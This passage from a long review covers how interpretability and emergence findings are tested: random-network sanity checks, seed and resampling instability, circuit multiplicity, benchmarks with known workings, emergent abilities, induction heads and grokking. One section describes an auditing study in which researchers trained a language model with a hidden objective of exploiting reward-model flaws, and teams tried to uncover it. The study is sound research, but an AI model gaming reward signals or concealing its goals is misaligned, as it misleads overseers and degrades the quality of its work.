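The audit is therefore weak evidence about the field. It shows that ten papers lack a particular kind of section, but their authors may still have considered the problem. Lin and Liu rightly say that their proposal doesn't depend on the counts, since the illusion with u and v would be just as possible if every paper had the section. They also anticipate the objection that authors would fill such sections with boilerplate, and want reviewers to look for real tests. For each core assumption, authors would have to provide a test, an analysis of how the conclusions would change without that assumption, or a statement of what result would count against it. Such a statement takes little work. For the six film reviews, the team could assume that the part it switched off matters because it handles negation, and say in advance that flipped labels on reviews without a negation would count against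 this.

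## Testing interpretability methods on random networks, repeated analyses and known systems

People who propose a new training method soon find out whether it raises benchmark scores. The researcher Zach Furman argues that work on AI capabilities can therefore get by with weak statistics, since an idea that looked good by luck will fail on the next benchmark. Interpretability has no score for whether an account of a network's workings is right, so interpretability researchers who keep the wider field's loose habits lack this protection. Furman's examples are saliency maps, the study of single neurons and sparse autoencoders. Each attracted great enthusiasm until later work found that much of the insight was noise or held only in selected cases. Furman admits that this is a bit harsh, and thinks the last two may still prove useful.

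Even in capability research, performance scores help catch methods that don't work, but they don't catch wrong explanations of why a method works. Batch normalization scored well for years, and those scores did not reveal that the explanation for its success was doubtful.

Furman wants researchers to ask, before they publish, where they could be fooling themselves and what test would reveal it. One such test is to apply an interpretability method to an untrained network. Researchers can also repeat an analysis with different but equally reasonable choices, or try the method on a system that people already understand.

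### Untrained networks

A method that explains how a trained network recognizes birds should give a clearly different explanation for a network with random weights, which cannot recognize them. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this test to saliency maps of image classifiers. They made maps before and after replacing trained weights with random numbers, either in the whole network at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or in one layer while the others stayed trained. For the simple model f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, a map based on gradients consists of the weights w₁ and w₂, so it has to change when they do.

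Some well-known methods failed. According to a later review, *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM produced maps that hardly depended on the network's parameters or training data. A crisp outline of a bird can look like an explanation even though a simple edge detector, which involves no learning, would draw one too.

Whether a saliency method passes the random-network test also depends on the images. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), each test image contained more than one object, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object for the trained network and gave visibly different maps for a random one, so it passed. Its earlier failure is a good reason to distrust its maps of ordinary photographs, but does not prove that it ignores the network's weights for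 every image.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues gave sparse autoencoders a similar test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In some versions they replaced the trained weights with random ones that had the same mean and variance. As a control, they also fed a trained model random noise in place of each word, generating new noise every time a word appeared. They then trained autoencoders on the activations of every version.

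To score a feature, a language model wrote a description of it from text that activated it. The language model then used the description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were ones that activate the feature. In the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest models.

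This can happen because a random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time. An autoencoder can find a feature for "not", and the language model can describe it correctly, although the network has learned nothing. Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained and random networks when they used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. A feature active only on "not" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose in the later layers of the trained networks but stayed low in the random ones, so most of the random networks' features responded to one or a few tokens.

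The trained models probably did have more abstract features, but the standard score did not reflect this. A high score is evidence that a description fits a feature. To attribute the feature to training, a researcher also needs to know how a random network scores.

### A dead salmon and a random BERT

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, and found some where the signal seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. If a researcher tests 1,000 unrelated quantities at the usual 5 per cent significance level, about 50 will appear significant by chance.

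*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment with a BERT language model whose weights were all random. The researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and found many activation patterns that correlated with whether a review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests would remove these correlations. A probe's result was harder to dismiss, because the probe could predict sentiment from the random network's activations better than chance. The words "superb" and "dreadful" still produce different activations after passing through random layers, and the probe can learn the difference.

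The paper therefore compares each finding with the same analysis of many random networks. If B random networks are tested and k of them score at least as high as the trained one, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If none of 100 random networks matches the trained one, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is still just below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The researchers used sentiment probes on 1,000 sentences to compare a trained BERT with 100 random networks. Every layer of the trained BERT did better than guessing, but no layer was distinguishable from the random networks at the 5 per cent level, meaning that at least five of the 100 did as well as the trained one. The later layers showed an upward trend, so a larger experiment might find a difference. With probes for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, only the middle layers did better than the random networks.

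The third test used a Pythia model with most of its weights randomized but its trained embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer, left intact. A probe then tried to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. It explained about 45 per cent of the variation from the embeddings alone. Random layers lowered this to about 38 per cent, while the trained model's last layers did clearly better. The trained layers did contribute to the model's representation of geography, but comparing the probe's results only with guessing would have attributed to those layers information that was already in the embeddings.

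A fully random network shows what a probe can find without any training. Comparing the trained network with one that keeps the trained embeddings but has random later layers shows what the trained later layers add. The paper calls passing such tests a low bar, because a wrong explanation can easily fit a trained network better than a random one.

### Identifiability

More broadly, the paper proposes treating an explanation of a network as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions the explanation should answer, which kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they measure error. For a circuit's faithfulness score, the question is what the model outputs when everything outside the circuit is turned off. The possible explanations are subsets of the model's parts, and the error is the difference between the circuit's output and the model's. Researchers would also report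 the remaining error, how much the explanation changes when they repeat the analysis, and which competing explanations the evidence rules out.

The task is identifiable if exactly one possible explanation has the smallest average error. Suppose the film-review network has two units, A and B, that both equal 1 if a review contains a negation and 0 if it doesn't. The output is 1 if either unit is 1. A researcher tests a circuit by setting the units outside it to 0.

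| Circuit | Review with a negation | Review without one | Without one, A forced to 1 | Without one, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| A and B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary reviews, three of the four possible circuits match the network perfectly, and testing more such reviews would not distinguish them. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B, since any argument for one applies equally to the other. Forcing the units to unusual values does distinguish the circuits, because only the one with both units predicts all the results. The completeness test that Wang and colleagues used would also rule out the A-only circuit, because the network still works when A is removed but the circuit does not.

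The example is easy because the researcher knows which two units to change. In a large network, backup pathways may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal them. Until someone finds such an intervention, researchers should report that either pathway would explain the data.

One objection is that a network really does implement some particular algorithm, so describing explanations as estimates concedes too much. The paper replies that a researcher who wants the true algorithm still needs evidence that singles it out. Others would choose the simplest explanation, which often helps but cannot break a tie between A and B. The framework still lets researchers choose questions that favour their preferred explanation, although readers would at least see the choice. It also exempts exploratory work, which includes much of what Olah and Jermyn defend.

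### Autoencoders with different seeds

If a sparse autoencoder finds the features that a model really uses, a second autoencoder trained on the same model should find them too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed. The two autoencoders in a pair order their features differently, so the researchers used an algorithm that matches each feature in one with a feature in the other to maximize the total similarity across matches.

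The measure of similarity was the cosine of the angle between two features' directions, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. A feature counted as shared if the cosine was at least 0.7 both for the weights that detect it and for the weights that write it back. This threshold allows angles of up to about 45 degrees, which is not especially strict, but two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions would almost never be that close.

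In Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, autoencoders trained on the same model shared only 30 per cent of their 131,000 features. In a smaller Pythia model, autoencoders with about 33,000 features shared 42 per cent. Even when Paulo and Belrose trained nine autoencoders on the Pythia model, about 35 per cent of the features in each one appeared in none of the other eight.

Features that appeared in more autoencoders had better descriptions on average, but some of the unshared ones were also easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated names of countries in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87 out of 1. A researcher who used another seed might not have found it. Autoencoders with the older L1 penalty overlapped more than those of the newer TopK type, which keeps a fixed number of features active. Larger autoencoders overlapped less, and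 longer training increased the overlap.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder gives a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but not a complete list of the features the model uses. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, suggest that the instability is less serious. They estimated how likely each feature was to reappear with another seed, and found that the stable features carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict the next token. Each unstable feature matters little on its own, and unstable features mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

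Their results also suggest that the unstable features are not just noise. Autoencoders with different seeds can find the same small region of activation space and divide it into different features, much as two people can describe positions on the same map using different axes, one north and east and the other north-east and south-east. The region is then identifiable even though the individual features are not, so a claim that a model represents something in that region can survive a change of seed.

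### Circuits from resampled data

Wang and colleagues traced the indirect object circuit by hand, but researchers now often use programs that score every connection in a network and keep the important ones. To measure a connection's effect exactly, a program has to change the connection and rerun the model for every prompt. Faster methods estimate the effect by multiplying the gradient (the slope of the output) by the size of the change. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) studies how much the results vary.

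Even the exact effects differed greatly between prompts for the same task. Their standard deviation was often about half their mean, and for scores from the simplest gradient method, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The program averages the scores over a set of prompts and keeps only the connections ranked above a cutoff, so a small change in the averages can add or remove many connections.

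The researchers repeated the analysis on GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model with a billion parameters. For each case, they made 100 datasets by sampling prompts at random from the original set, with replacement. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The index averaged 0.56 across models and tasks, the same as for two circuits of 100 connections that share 72 of them (72/128). New datasets from the same generator gave 0.79, and paraphrased prompts gave 0.80. Resampling is meant to imitate drawing new data, so the gap between 0.56 and 0.79 is puzzling, and the lower figure may exaggerate the instability.

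Changing the method had larger effects. In the instruction-trained Llama model, two circuits for the indirect object task, one with nine connections and the other with six, shared only one connection out of 14 in total, an index of 0.071. But both gave a different output from the full model on about 69 per cent of prompts, and there is little reason to expect two poor circuits to agree. A better example comes from a task in which the model has to name a later year than the one in the prompt. Circuits with 10 and 28 connections shared only three, although each matched the full model on about 80 per cent of prompts.

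Méloux and colleagues do not treat this instability as proof that circuits are unidentifiable. More data or a better approximation could reduce it, whereas units A and B in the earlier example would remain tied even with unlimited data. As a tentative starting point, they suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resampled datasets.

### Filing an explanation with a regulator

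Instability matters in practice if someone has to rely on the explanation. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to file technical documentation, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms". A provider might offer a circuit as evidence, though the Act does not require one. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, asks whether two competent analysts with the same model and software would file compatible statements.

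Mahale listed published options for seven choices an analyst makes, such as how to switch off connections and how to measure performance, and fixed the analysis plan beforehand. One option failed to run, and the remaining combinations gave 15,840 analyses of GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. More than half of the analyses produced no circuit that met their own threshold, which left 7,561. A program then turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers were mainly responsible and how widely the circuit was spread.

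| Statement | Share of analyses |
|---|---|
| Early layers, widely distributed | 41.1% |
| Late layers, sparse | 28.5% |
| Late layers, moderately distributed | 8.7% |
| Six other statements | 21.7% |

The chance that two randomly chosen analyses agree is roughly the sum of the squared shares of all nine statements, or 26.8 per cent. The flip rate, the chance that they disagree, is therefore 73.2 per cent. Mahale proposes that a statement is fit to file only if at least 80 per cent of reasonable analyses support it, or 95 per cent under a stricter rule. The most common statement here was supported by 41 per cent of analyses, and the second most common contradicted it about which layers were responsible.

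That 73.2 per cent figure overstates how far the analysts would disagree about the mechanism. The circuits had between 10 and 10,000 connections, and size affects both parts of the statement. Mahale reports what happens when this and other sources of variation are removed:

| Comparison | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All analyses | 73.2% |
| Same performance measure | 59.4% |
| Statement mentions only the layers | 57.3% |
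| Statement mentions only the layers, and circuits are the same size | 27.1% |
| Random circuits of the same size, layers only | 38.2% |

With size held fixed, the circuits agree more than random ones do, so they contain some information about the model. The remaining 27.1 per cent disagreement still exceeds the 20 per cent limit Mahale had set in advance. That figure also averages very different cases. Circuits with 5,000 or more connections always produced the same statement, because they involve so much of the network. Under the original two-part statement, circuits with 1,000 or 2,000 connections disagreed more than half the time.

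About a third of the analyses produced circuits with only 10 connections. The smallest circuits gave the right answer on about 51 per cent of examples. If "right" means preferring the correct name to the other one, that is about chance, and a competent analyst who checked would not report such a circuit. Each setting came from published software, but that doesn't make every combination defensible.

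The experiment also covers only one small model and one task, so the rate of disagreement could be higher or lower for other systems. It still gives a regulator good reason to reject a statement based on a single circuit analysis.

### Whether different circuits do the same thing

Circuits with different connections might perform the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested this with a copying task. A model sees a sequence of unrelated words such as A B C D, then some other words, then A B C again, and should continue with D. The researchers used five Pythia models and drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture. They extracted three circuits for each combination of model and word set, 75 in all.

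In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, most of the difference between circuits for rare and common words came from repeating the extraction on a different sample. Circuits for rare and common words had an average Jaccard index of 0.37, while circuits from different samples of the same frequency band had an index of 0.39. Only 21 to 27 per cent of connections appeared in all three extractions for a band. Even so, a circuit extracted from one sample did about as well on the other samples as on its own.

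The researchers then tested connections that the program had selected for only one of the five conditions. If these connections handled rare words, for example, they should help with rare words more than with common ones. Adding them to the connections shared by all conditions helped the other conditions 81 to 97 per cent as much as the one they were selected for. In all but the smallest model, connections selected in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the full circuits' performance.

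Such a result could mean that the tests are too weak to detect different mechanisms. To check this, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small models to follow two rules and confirmed that each rule relied on different components. Their methods detected the difference in both structure and function.

To test whether the 7,561 circuits might all be versions of one mechanism, Mahale compared which examples each circuit got right. Any two circuits agreed on about 60 per cent of examples, but this gave a kappa of only 0.015, meaning they agreed hardly more often than they would if their successes were unrelated. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

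The two papers draw different conclusions, but their data do not conflict. Circuits that perform well may be interchangeable even if poor ones fail in different ways. Both papers found that repeated analyses select different connections. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a slow algorithm that removes connections one at a time, with one setting for each model, and nearly all their circuits performed well. Mahale used faster gradient-based methods with many settings, and some of the circuits could barely do the task. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tried a gradient-based method at the same circuit size, it recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the accuracy of the four larger models, compared with 79 to 99 per cent for the slow algorithm.

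The claim of "one mechanism" is still slightly stronger than the evidence supports. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78 to 93 per cent of examples. The circuits' average accuracies were between 88 and 96 per cent, so they would agree on roughly 79 to 92 per cent of examples even if their mistakes were unrelated. The agreement figures therefore add little, and the evidence for one mechanism comes mainly from the experiments in which the researchers moved circuits and connections between conditions.

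Both papers give analysts reason to repeat the extraction before reporting a circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend keeping the connections that most extractions select. Mahale would also have the analyst tell a regulator how many reasonable analyses support the resulting statement.

### Systems with known workings

Analysts who agree could all be making the same mistake. To check whether they are right, researchers need a system they already understand. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied common methods from neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a microprocessor that ran early video games. Engineers know how every part of it works. Jonas and Kording used a simulation of the chip and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours.

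"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports the effects of removing each of the 3,510 transistors, one at a time, from a simulated microprocessor running three video games. Removing any of 1,565 transistors changed nothing, and removing any of another 1,560 made all three games fail. Removing one of the rest stopped only one or two games, so a researcher could have claimed to have found a "Donkey Kong transistor". It would have been correct that the game failed without that transistor, but the transistor performs an elementary operation, such as a step in adding numbers, that happens to matter for one game and not the others. Other methods were no better. For example, the activity of some transistors varied with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although no transistor's function is to represent brightness.

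The study is a reason for caution about labels such as "name mover head", which describe more than the observed effect of removing a part. It does not show that interpretability methods fail in the same way. Neural networks differ from microprocessors, and the "name mover" label was also based on examining the heads' weights and testing predictions about new prompts.

InterpBench, which Rohan Gupta and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a collection of small transformers, the type of network behind language models, with circuits that the researchers chose in advance. They begin with a simple program and assign each of its steps to a part of the network. During training, they replace a step's value with its value on another input and make the same replacement in the corresponding part of the network. Training pushes the network to respond as the program does and penalizes any effect that parts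 outside the chosen circuit have on the output. Someone can then run a circuit-discovery method on the network and count how many of the right connections it finds.

When one of InterpBench's creators suggested this approach in reply to Furman, Furman agreed that it was valuable but saw a problem. Researchers who train a network realistically can't be sure it learned the algorithm they expected, but a network forced to learn a particular algorithm may not resemble those that people want to understand. A method could do well on InterpBench by exploiting the tidy structure that this forced training produces. Furman therefore thinks that a high score on such a benchmark cannot replace ordinary scientific care the way a high score on a capability benchmark sometimes can.

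In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a game that partly avoids the dilemma, because they hid an objective in a realistic language model instead of a circuit. The objective was to get high scores from reward models, the systems that rate a language model's answers during training, even when this made the answers worse. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about flaws in reward models. According to one document, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws, and it began to exploit others that it had encountered only in the documents.

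Four teams that did not know the model's objective had three days to investigate the model, and three of them found the objective. Those three used sparse autoencoders, conversations with the model and searches of its training data. The fourth team could only talk to the model, without access to its weights or training data. This is only weak evidence that looking inside the model helps, because if access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a one in four chance that it would be the team with less access.

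The successful teams also had both the weights and the training data, so the result cannot show how much interpretability contributed. The researchers knew the model's objective because of the invented documents, but those documents gave the teams something to search for. If an objective developed by accident during ordinary training, there might be no such documents to find.

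## Sudden changes in ability, studied through curves and mechanisms

A language model's average loss falls smoothly as the model grows, but some of its abilities seem to appear suddenly. To find out why, researchers have used benchmark scores, scaling plots, repeated training runs and studies of networks' internal workings.

### The 2022 reports and the scoring rule

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. The paper collected dozens of examples from published results. GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until the version with 13 billion parameters, which did much better. On MMLU, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while some with 70 to 280 billion clearly did. Extrapolating from the small models' scores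 would not have predicted these gains, so people worried that a dangerous ability might also appear without warning.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the scoring rule creates many of these jumps. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as right only if every token is right. A model that gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰.

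| Per-token accuracy | Share of whole answers right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.70 adds less than 3 percentage points to the score, while raising it from 0.80 to 0.99 adds 80. Small tests make the early progress even harder to see. On a 100-question test, a model with a per-token accuracy of 0.60 would score zero more than half the time.

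Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on GPT-3 models that multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit ones. When they kept the same answers but scored each by the number of token edits needed to correct it, the jump became a steady improvement. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance under the original strict rule. In BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two scoring rules, exact match or picking the right option. The researchers also made image classifiers seem to gain an ability suddenly by giving credit only when a whole set of images was classified correctly.

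Rescoring the same answers is good evidence, because nothing about the models changed. But the GPT-3 test had only four models, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next, so it could not rule out a real jump between those two sizes. The 92 per cent figure would mean less if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two rules anyway. Schaeffer and colleagues claim that some reported emergent abilities are probably artefacts, not that such abilities are impossible.

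### Jumps that remain

Wei and colleagues had already considered the scoring rule as an explanation for sudden jumps. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answers improved in small models while the scores stayed flat. They thought the scoring rule was an incomplete explanation because it did not show why the scores rose at a particular model size or help predict that size. Whether an ability appears suddenly also depends on how it is defined. Someone who needs a whole sum to be right will notice a jump in usefulness, even if the model improved gradually.

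In a multiple-choice test the answer is a single token, so there are no probabilities to multiply, but the score still depends on a threshold. If a model gives the right option a probability of 0.28 and a wrong one 0.30, a small improvement turns a failure into a success. The average over many questions can still rise smoothly, unless many of them cross the threshold at about the same model size. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) point out that forecasting such scores also requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options.

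Some jumps remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) measured the probability models assigned to the right answers on MMLU and a similar test. That probability also began to improve only once the models' general loss fell below a certain level. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer cannot solve without a minimum number of layers, whatever the metric.

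More recent work has made some of the jumps easier to predict. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) gave models part of a worked solution to benchmark problems. Accuracy rose smoothly with the amount of help, even for models that scored near zero without it. The researchers fitted a single S-shaped curve relating accuracy to a weighted sum of the amount of help and the logarithm of computing power, then set the help to zero to forecast unaided scores.

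They tried this on Delphi, a series of models trained with between 3 × 10¹⁸ and 10²³ arithmetic operations. Without hints, the models scored close to zero on GSM8K until training reached about 10²² operations. When shown half the words of a solution, every model trained with at least 9 × 10¹⁸ operations scored above 7 per cent. The best version of the method used only models trained with up to 10²⁰ operations, and it predicted the largest model's score of 25.9 per cent to within 3 points, although that model was trained with a thousand times as many operations. An ordinary scaling law's prediction was 13 points too low. Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints cut the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

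This is strong evidence that some apparently sudden gains are predictable. The method does not help with abilities that nobody has thought to test, because it needs a set of problems with solutions. The largest Delphi model was also trained only once, and another seed might have given a different score.

Poor tuning may make some jumps in ability look larger than they are. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) found that small models are much more sensitive to their training settings than larger ones. The share of randomly chosen settings that gave a nearly optimal loss rose from 7.9 per cent for models with 4 million parameters to 28.1 per cent for those with 134 million. A researcher who tries only a few settings at each size will therefore put the small models at a disadvantage. The experiments measured loss, so they don't show how much poor tuning contributes to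 jumps in particular abilities.

### Runs that succeed and runs that fail

Most scaling plots show one training run at each size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports results from small transformers trained to add numbers, with 200 random seeds at each size. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew.

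Suppose failed runs score 5 per cent and successful ones 95.

| Model size | Runs that succeed | Mean score | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 23% | 5% |
| 2 | 40% | 41% | 5% |
| 4 | 60% | 59% | 95% |
| 8 | 80% | 77% | 95% |

The mean score rises by 18 points each time the size doubles, but no individual model scores anywhere near the means of 41 and 59 per cent. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 54 per cent chance of seeing a single clean jump, and the size at which it appears depends on luck. There is a 39 per cent chance that a larger model will fail where a smaller one succeeded. In the remaining cases, all four models succeed or all four fail.

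The scoring rule does not explain the split, because the runs still formed two groups when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which is a continuous measure. Chance does not explain the whole effect either. On a counting task, one-layer models never managed sequences longer than those in training, however wide the researchers made them. Models need a minimum size to learn such a task, but that minimum can be well below the size at which most runs succeed.

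Counting also showed how a mean can mislead in the other direction. As the researchers widened the networks, average accuracy fell and then rose again. It fell only because a smaller share of runs succeeded, while the successful runs kept improving throughout.

Training hundreds of large language models would cost too much, so the researchers took Qwen2.5 models, reset the final attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained them further on news text mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mixture with the smaller, half-billion-parameter model. When 5 per cent of the text was MMLU questions, most runs scored near zero. At 10 per cent, some runs scored near zero and others scored around the level of guessing or better. Above 20 per cent, all the runs reached that level. A model three times as large reached it in every run with the 10 per cent mixture.

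In this experiment, the ability that appeared suddenly was mostly the ability to answer with a valid option, since guessing at random among the valid options scores 25 per cent. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had also traced differences in MMLU scores to the multiple-choice format. Partly resetting a trained model differs from training one from scratch, so the evidence about ordinary large models is indirect.

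A grammar experiment shows more clearly that runs can learn different things. Models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct rule, which moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, and another rule, which moves the first auxiliary. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" and the other gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" On such sentences, most six-layer models scored 100 per cent and some scored 0, while three-layer models clustered around 70. If 70 per cent of the six-layer models had learned the correct rule and the rest had learned the other, both groups would have averaged about 70 per cent.

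### Induction heads

Repeated runs show how often a model acquires an ability, but not what changes inside it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) linked one sudden change to induction heads, a kind of attention head. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it, so after "A B … A" it raises the probability of B.

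The researchers measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 early in training, between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th token. Induction heads formed during the same period, and the loss curve had a visible bump. Single-layer models showed none of these changes, as expected, because an ordinary transformer needs heads in two successive layers to do induction.

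In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, a model became better at completing "Dursleys", which had already appeared in the text. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". An induction head should cause this error, but the average loss would not reveal it.

Olsson and colleagues gave six arguments that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning, and rated each argument separately for different types of model. A dash means they gave no rating.

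| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Changing the architecture shifts both | Medium | Medium | Weak |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong | Medium | – |
| The heads can also do more abstract copying | – | – | Plausibility only |
| The heads' mechanism explains the effect | Weak | – | – |
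| Large models resemble small ones | – | – | Analogy only |

For the second argument, the researchers changed the attention heads so that they could look up a token by the token before it, which makes induction possible in a single layer. Single-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier than they had without the change. This is much better evidence than the match in timing, although another mechanism that depends on the same change could also have contributed.

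Removing the heads, which is the most direct test, eliminated almost all in-context learning in small models without MLPs. The researchers did not run this test on their large models, and they had only about 15 snapshots of each one's training, so the evidence from timing is also weaker for those models. They found a head in a 13-billion-parameter model that copied random sequences and also matched words between English, French and German. This shows that induction heads can do more than literal copying, but not how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on them.

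The researchers suggest that the dates might instead match because this is when a model learns to combine its layers, which would allow both induction heads and other useful mechanisms to form. There is therefore good evidence that induction heads contribute to the ability, but it is still uncertain whether they account for most of it in large models. Redwood Research's causal scrubbing test also suggests that the mechanism is more complex than usually described.

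### Random timing and attention patterns

Each of the 34 models in that study came from a single run. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, combined repeated runs with a study of mechanisms. They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds per size. In one task, a model had to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. All ten runs at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, but some smaller models never did. The timing varied between seeds, and larger models learned earlier on average.

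For each run, the researchers found the first saved version of the model that could do the task. They took its attention patterns and patched them into the version saved just before. Patching 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance. This also worked for other tasks, including the indirect object task that Wang and colleagues had studied.

The patch shows that the earlier model could already use these patterns but had not learned to produce them. But the two versions were usually only 1,000 steps apart in a training run of 143,000. Much earlier in training, other parts of the network might also have been missing. The researchers also chose the 16 heads by their effect on the same prompt, which makes a large effect more likely.

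In a cleaner test on an artificial task, each output depended on 3 of 16 input bits. Networks normally learned the outputs in sudden steps, in an order that varied with the random seed. When the researchers biased attention towards the relevant bits, the network learned almost immediately, so finding those bits was the main obstacle, at least for this task.

### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out almost everything that a very small network does. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 50 is 150, so the answer is 37. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the training data, when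 its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

Changing the scoring rule would not remove this jump, because the test loss, a continuous measure, also stayed high and then fell suddenly.

The network's algorithm works like a clock with 113 hours:

1. Represent each number, a and b, as a rotation around a circle.
2. Combine the two rotations. Going past a full turn brings the total back to the start, so the remainder needs no separate calculation.
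3. For each possible answer c, rotate back by c. The score is the cosine of the angle that remains, which is largest when c is the right answer.

The score is cos(w(a + b − c)), where w is the angle for one unit. The network stores the sine and cosine of each rotation and combines them with standard identities, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

One circle would not separate the answers well, because the right answer would score 1 and its two neighbours on the circle would score 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles. Adding 1 to a number moves it 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps around, depending on the circle, where each step is 1/113 of a turn. Numbers that are neighbours on one circle are usually far apart on the others. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5, and an answer that is one too high scores about −2.

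Nanda and colleagues checked the account in several ways. They found that these five patterns explained 95 per cent of the variation in the network's outputs. Removing any one of them greatly increased the loss, while removing everything else from the outputs reduced the loss by 70 per cent. An explanation that merely resembled the network's behaviour would be unlikely to pass both removal tests.

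Because the researchers knew the algorithm, they could also track it during training with two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when only the five patterns are kept in the outputs. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when those patterns are removed. Excluded loss should be low while the network is memorizing and should rise as the network comes to depend on the circles.

| Passes through the data | Ordinary loss | Change inside the network |
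|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | Training loss falls; test loss stays high | The network memorizes examples |
| 1,400–9,400 | Both stay nearly flat | Excluded loss rises and restricted loss starts to fall as the algorithm forms |
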